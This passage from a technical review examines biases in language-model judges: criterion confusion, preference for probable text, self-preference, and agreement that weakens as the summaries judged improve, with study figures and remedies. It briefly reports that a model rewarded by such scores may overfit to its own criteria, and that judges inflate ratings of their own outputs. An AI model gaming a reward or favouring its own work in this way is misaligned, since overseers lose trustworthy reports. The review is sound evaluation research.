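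Where researchers compared the judge's scores with human ratings, the average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, depending on the aspect and the coefficient. Overall quality had the highest averages, from 0.47 to 0.71. Coherence averaged 0.35 to 0.54, and fluency about 0.35. These averages may be too high, because researchers whose judge disagreed badly with people have a reason to drop the judge or leave out the comparison. Many aspects also have few results to average. Yang and colleagues found only three to eight per coefficient for aspects such as factuality and adequacy.

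## Experiments on what the scores respond to

A correlation with human ratings doesn't explain why a particular text got a high score. A judge model might be rating coherence, as instructed, or it might be rating something that usually accompanies coherence, such as correct spelling or familiar wording. To tell these apart, researchers have edited texts in controlled ways, or sorted them by probability, author or quality, and compared the scores.

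### Ratings of one aspect that respond to another

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found that GPT-3.5's ratings of SummEval summaries on one aspect sometimes correlated better with human ratings of a different aspect than with human ratings of the same aspect. GPT-3.5's ratings for the four aspects were also mostly more alike than people's ratings were. To investigate, they designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one aspect of a text without affecting unrelated aspects.

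They applied the edits to 1,000 texts: summaries of news and conversations, paraphrases, and descriptions of structured data. GPT-4 had written or revised 800 of these. Simple rules produced four kinds of edit, and GPT-4 produced the other 14 from hand-written examples. Human annotators checked a sample to see which aspects each edit should affect. When they had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the intended aspects 94.4% of the time. The judge models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus.

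In one original summary, Josh wants to buy a tablet, and Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung would be cheaper. In an edited version, Brian tells him that Apple is the best brand and that he should avoid Samsung. The edited version contradicts the source, but its grammar is still perfect. Edits of this kind nevertheless lowered GPT-3.5's grammaticality ratings by an average of 2.78 points. The original texts generally scored around 5 out of 5, so the edited ones scored about 2.2.

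The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average ratings fell after four of the edits:

| Edit | Aspect it should damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Sentences swapped | coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sentence deleted | informativeness | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
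| Facts reversed | non-contradiction | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

Spelling mistakes and false facts lowered the ratings on every criterion. Reversing the facts in a summary arguably makes it less informative, but not less grammatical. Swapping sentences barely changed the coherence rating, and deleting a sentence barely changed the informativeness rating. So someone who used these ratings to find incoherent texts would mostly find texts with factual errors or bad spelling.

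GPT-4, which Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, was better at lowering the rating for the damaged aspect but worse at leaving the other ratings unchanged. Prometheus was worst at both. GPT-3.5 gave similar ratings whether the prompt contained a detailed definition, a short one or only the name of the aspect, and the confusion between aspects persisted when the criterion was blank. This suggests that the models apply a default standard of quality, in which grammar and contradictions count heavily, and that naming an aspect adjusts it only a little. Such a default might also explain why merging several definitions improved GPTScore's ratings of how interesting a text is.

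Unlike G-Eval, these judges wrote an analysis before each rating, and GPT-3.5's analyses included remarks about other aspects. Outputting only a score prevents such remarks from affecting the rating, but probably doesn't remove the default idea of quality behind the confusion between aspects.

When a model rates several aspects in one answer, its later ratings also tend to follow earlier ones, because each rating becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate all four SummEval aspects in one response. Its coherence and consistency ratings had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. With GPT-3.5, the Kendall correlation for coherence fell from 0.400 when coherence came first to 0.368 when it came last. G-Eval avoids this problem by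 using a separate prompt for each aspect, so there is good reason to keep the prompts separate even though combining them would save money.

Scores also reflect a bias toward certain numbers. On a scale of 1 to 100, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave scores such as 90 and 95 far more often than 92 and rarely went below 60, so the scale has far fewer than 100 points in practice.

### Why probable text is not always good text

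GPTScore depends on better text being more probable. This fails when there are many good ways to say something, because the probability is divided among them. Suppose a summary can begin with a stock phrase, such as "The council said that", or with any of 20 more informative openings. If the judge model gives the stock phrase a probability of 0.2 and splits the remaining 0.8 equally among the other openings, each of those gets 0.04. The model is four times as likely to produce an informative opening as the stock phrase, but the stock phrase scores higher than any one of them, with a log-probability of −1.61 compared with −3.22.

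Now suppose every choice in the summary is like this one. A text that always takes the stock phrase averages −1.61 per choice, and a text that never does averages −3.22. A writer who uses each phrase as often as the model predicts would average

0.2 × (−1.61) + 0.8 × (−3.22) = −2.90.

With the sign reversed, this average is the entropy of the distribution. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes that good text has an information content (its negative log-probability) close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much more information reads as strange, and text with much less reads as dull. Quality ratings for several tasks gave this idea preliminary support. If it is right, quality rises with probability up to a certain point and then falls.

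GPTScore differs somewhat because it uses the probability of a text given an article and an instruction. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) notes that earlier work on such conditional models found relationships between probability and quality that don't appear in unconditional ones, and that developers tune aligned models to produce only text that a reward model rates highly, which could change the relationship again. So the argument from entropy is a reason to test GPTScore's assumption, but it doesn't refute it.

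### How strongly judges and people respond to probability

The most direct support for GPTScore's assumption comes from *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz, 2025), which correlated simple features of SummEval summaries with ratings of their relevance and coherence. The ratings came from people and from several GPT models, and included the GPT-4 ratings released with G-Eval. The features included word counts, readability scores, similarity to the article and conditional perplexity. Conditional perplexity correlated most strongly with both the human and the GPT ratings.

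Conditional perplexity is the summary's perplexity given the article, computed here with Microsoft's phi-2 model. Ranking summaries from lowest to highest conditional perplexity gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest GPTScore, if GPTScore uses the mean and has no instruction. The result shows that this kind of score contains information about quality, but most of its competitors were crude measures, such as syllable counts, that are easy to outperform.

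It also doesn't show whether judge models respond to probability more than they should. If clear summaries are more probable, even an ideal judge's ratings would correlate with probability. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by measuring where the judge and people differ. For each text, they:

1. computed its log-probability given the input and the task;
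2. had the judge model rate it with a renormalized, probability-weighted score, as in G-Eval;
3. rescaled the judge's and the human scores to the same mean and range, and subtracted the human score;
4. calculated the Spearman correlation between the log-probabilities and these differences.

Ohi and colleagues call the result the BiasScore. A positive value means that the judge overrates probable texts and underrates improbable ones. For descriptions of structured data, GPT-3.5 had a BiasScore of 0.38 over all criteria, and Llama 2 13B had 0.17. For corrections of ungrammatical sentences, they had 0.43 and 0.21. GPT-3.5 didn't provide the necessary probabilities, so the researchers used Llama's for both judges. In the data task, GPT-3.5's bias was larger for relevance (0.43) than for fluency (0.26). That makes sense, because probable sentences are often fluent, but an improbable sentence can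 still report the right facts.

A rough formula helps interpret these numbers. Let a be the judge's correlation with log-probability, b people's correlation with it, and c the judge's correlation with people. For Pearson correlations and scores with equal spread,

BiasScore = (a − b) / √(2 − 2c).

GPT-3.5's ratings on the data task had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings. Given that figure, a BiasScore of 0.38 means that the correlation with probability was about 0.39 higher for GPT-3.5's ratings than for people's.

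The formula also gives a BiasScore for GPTScore. If a metric is just the log-probability, then a is 1 and b equals c, so its BiasScore is √((1 − c)/2). For a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings, which is typical for GPTScore on SummEval, the BiasScore is 0.55. No experiment is needed to find this bias, because a score made only of probabilities can't reflect anything else that people value.

Ohi and colleagues used total log-probabilities, which are lower for longer texts, so a judge that underrated long texts would get a positive BiasScore for that reason alone. But judge models are better known for favoring long texts, which would lower the score.

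Stureborg and colleagues found a similar bias in news summaries with a prompt derived from G-Eval's. They grouped SummEval summaries by rating and computed each group's average perplexity, this time without the article. The summaries GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, compared with 5.34 for those it rated 5. For the experts' ratings, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. Part of this gap between GPT-4 and the experts may come from GPT-4 giving 5s to a different share of the summaries. The results for the articles are harder to explain away. Articles whose summaries GPT-4 rated 5 had an average perplexity of 6.51, compared with 8.32 for those whose summaries it rated 2, while the experts' groups differed by only 0.04. GPT-4 apparently gave higher ratings to summaries of more predictable articles.

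This evidence supports a weak version of GPTScore's assumption. Probability given the source helps predict human ratings, at least for the older systems in SummEval, but people's ratings depend on it much less than GPTScore does. The concern about dull text is also greatest for newer systems, because their output has fewer errors that would lower its probability.

### Preference for model-written text

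If a language model writes by choosing probable words, a score based on its probabilities will tend to favor its own writing. Liu, Moosavi and Lin tested this for GPTScore and similar metrics by having a range of models both write and score summaries of 500 articles from each of two news datasets. The evaluators tended to give inflated scores to summaries from their own underlying model, most of all when the writer and the evaluator also matched in size and fine-tuning. The effect was stronger when they scored summaries against the article than against a human-written reference. Evaluators also gave higher scores to writers fine-tuned on the same dataset. For example, T5 evaluators tuned on XSum scored a BART model tuned on XSum above a plain T5 model.

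Liu and colleagues found signs that G-Eval favors text written by language models, even though it doesn't score the text's probability. They used an existing dataset in which annotators had compared news summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). They grouped the comparisons by whether people preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or judged the two a tie. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the human summaries.

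The gaps were small, with all six averages between roughly 3.75 and 4. G-Eval's scores also followed human preferences to some extent, because human-written summaries scored higher in the group where people preferred them.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that good summaries are hard to evaluate. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was only 0.07, where 0 is chance. With two equally popular options, that would mean two annotators agree about 53.5% of the time, rather than 50%. The second is that the model may use the same concept of good writing to evaluate text as to generate it.

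Annotators agreed so little that the group where people "preferred the human summary" contains many pairs that other annotators would have judged differently. This makes it less surprising that G-Eval favored the same source in all three groups. But noise doesn't explain why it favored GPT-3.5, because an unbiased judge should have been about evenly split overall if people were.

The two explanations also have different implications for training. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained with G-Eval scores as its reward may overfit to its own criteria instead of getting better at the task. A shared preference would cause this, since the model would be rewarded for writing that it already tends to produce, but noisy human labels would not.

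### Later tests of self-preference

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri measured GPT-4's preference for its own answers in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), using conversations where people had voted for one of two answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When people preferred the other answer, it agreed with them in 118 of 278 (42.5%). The difference, 0.520, is their measure of bias.

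People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, which makes the result less damning than it looks. Its answers were usually better, so some of the 278 votes against it were probably close calls or mistakes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out the same problem with simply comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives others, and uses judgments from other sources as a stand-in for true quality.

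Another confounder is that a judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also be unable to recognize a correct answer, and so might choose its own wrong answer by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer, and checked whether the judge chose that answer just as often.

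Across 16 models and nine datasets, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On a set of open-ended instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1% of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points, so a large preference remained.

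Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, still found self-preference in newer models, even with criteria that a program can check. Among answers that failed a criterion, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, the ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B.

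GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, so its ratio is based on a small number of errors. A strong programmer's mistakes may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty. The ratio was still 13.74 among the hardest. On a test of following simple instructions, the ratio was 1.47, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 2.53, so GPT-5 may not be biased on that test. On medical conversations, after adjusting for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did. The Llama judges showed no such preference.

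Self-preference seems real but uneven, and smaller than early measurements implied. Most of those measurements come from judges comparing two answers directly, and Pombal and colleagues found the bias considerably larger in that setup than when judges score one answer at a time. G-Eval scores one answer at a time, so it should be among the less affected methods.

Researchers disagree about whether familiar wording causes self-preference, but it is probably one cause among several. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested favored low-perplexity answers about equally whether or not the models had written them. The researchers suggest that self-preference exists because a model's own text has low perplexity, but they couldn't test this for GPT-4, whose perplexities weren't available. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to a model's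 ability to recognize its own output and to the output's length than to perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a judge on pairs of answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log-perplexity. The judge still favored English answers over Chinese ones of equal perplexity.

### Agreement that varies with the system judged

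A judge can agree well with people about one system's summaries and poorly about another's. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) grouped SummEval's summaries by the system that wrote them, with 100 summaries from each of 12 systems. For consistency, ChatGPT's correlation with the human ratings differed by up to 0.5 between systems. In samples this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between the highest and lowest of 12 correlations, but probably not one of 0.5.

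They then asked whether agreement depends on how good a system is. For each system i, they calculated two numbers:

- Qᵢ, the average human rating of its summaries;
- Pᵢ, the correlation between the judge's and the human ratings of those summaries.

The meta-correlation is the correlation between Q and P across the systems. For example, if four systems have average ratings of 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 4.9, and the judge's correlations with people are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the Spearman meta-correlation is −1, because agreement falls every time quality rises. A value near 0 would mean agreement doesn't depend on quality.

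| Judge or metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reason then score | −0.042 | −0.811 | −0.748 | −0.559 |
| ChatGPT, multiple choice | −0.175 | −0.818 | −0.622 | −0.350 |
| GPT-4, reason then score | −0.531 | −0.600 | −0.839 | −0.958 |
| BARTScore | −0.916 | −0.266 | 0.154 | −0.769 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.000 | −0.490 | −0.420 | −0.420 |

With 12 systems, a Spearman correlation must be beyond about ±0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, so the smaller values are inconclusive. The larger ones are almost all negative. BARTScore's −0.916 for coherence is especially relevant to GPTScore because their formulas are so similar. One would expect this result if probability separates broken summaries from decent ones but not decent ones from good ones.

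Shen and colleagues conclude that the judges become less reliable as summaries improve. At least some of this pattern could arise because a stronger system's summaries vary less in quality, which lowers the correlation even if the judge is equally accurate. For example, if a judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the true quality of a weak system's summaries has a standard deviation of 1, the judge's correlation with true quality is 1/√(1² + 0.5²), or 0.89. For a strong system whose summaries have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it is 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.5²), or 0.37. This probably matters most for consistency, where SummEval's ratings vary least, and less for relevance.

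ChatGPT with the reason-then-score prompt picked the system that people preferred in an average of 58.5 of 66 pairs. Among the 11 pairs with the closest human ratings, it was right in only seven, the same number as a fine-tuned BARTScore. It is therefore less reliable for a developer choosing between two good systems of similar quality.

These prompts resemble G-Eval's in using SummEval's definitions and a scale of 1 to 5, but the model either writes a one-sentence reason before its score or picks from five described options. Neither prompt includes generated evaluation steps, and Shen and colleagues took a single answer at temperature 0, without probability weighting. G-Eval's weighting could reduce the problem by breaking ties among a strong system's summaries. But the pattern appears with both prompts, with GPT-4 and with BARTScore, which produces almost no ties. It most likely applies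 to G-Eval as well, though the exact figures don't carry over.

### Attempted remedies

Criterion confusion has been the hardest problem to fix. Hu and colleagues tried telling the models to consider only the given criterion, having them list relevant errors before rating, having them check and revise their evaluations, and adding the definitions of other criteria to the prompt. These changes helped to varying degrees, but none had a generally significant effect.

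Likelihood bias responded better. Ohi and colleagues selected the eight training examples with the strongest bias and put them in the prompt with their human scores. The "before" figures come from prompts with eight random examples, so the improvement isn't just from having examples:

| Task and judge | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Correlation with people before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
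| Data descriptions, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data descriptions, Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar correction, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction, Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

GPT-3.5 kept most of its bias, and few of the changes in grammar correction were statistically significant. The method also needs human ratings for the task, and a summarization prompt with eight examples would be very long because each example would include a full article.

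Sadeghi and colleagues added a hint to G-Eval's prompt that lists the features most correlated with human ratings, such as perplexity and readability. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.34 for GPT-4.1-mini's coherence ratings and from 0.39 to 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini's relevance ratings. A model is unlikely to calculate perplexity while it produces a rating, so if these small gains are real, the hint presumably works in some other way.

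Shen and colleagues suggest detecting an unreliable judge by rating the same summaries with both of their prompts and checking whether the ratings agree. Across the 12 systems, they compared the agreement between the prompts with the reason-then-score prompt's agreement with people. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.727 for fluency and 0.685 for consistency, but only 0.168 for relevance, so the check would miss problems with relevance ratings. The check also has no clear threshold for when to bring in human raters.

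To reduce self-preference, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends a majority vote of several models, excluding any judge related to the system being evaluated. Pombal and colleagues tested a vote of five judges from different model families on the instruction-following task, without excluding any. The panel was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including accurate judges contributed more to the improvement than using different families.
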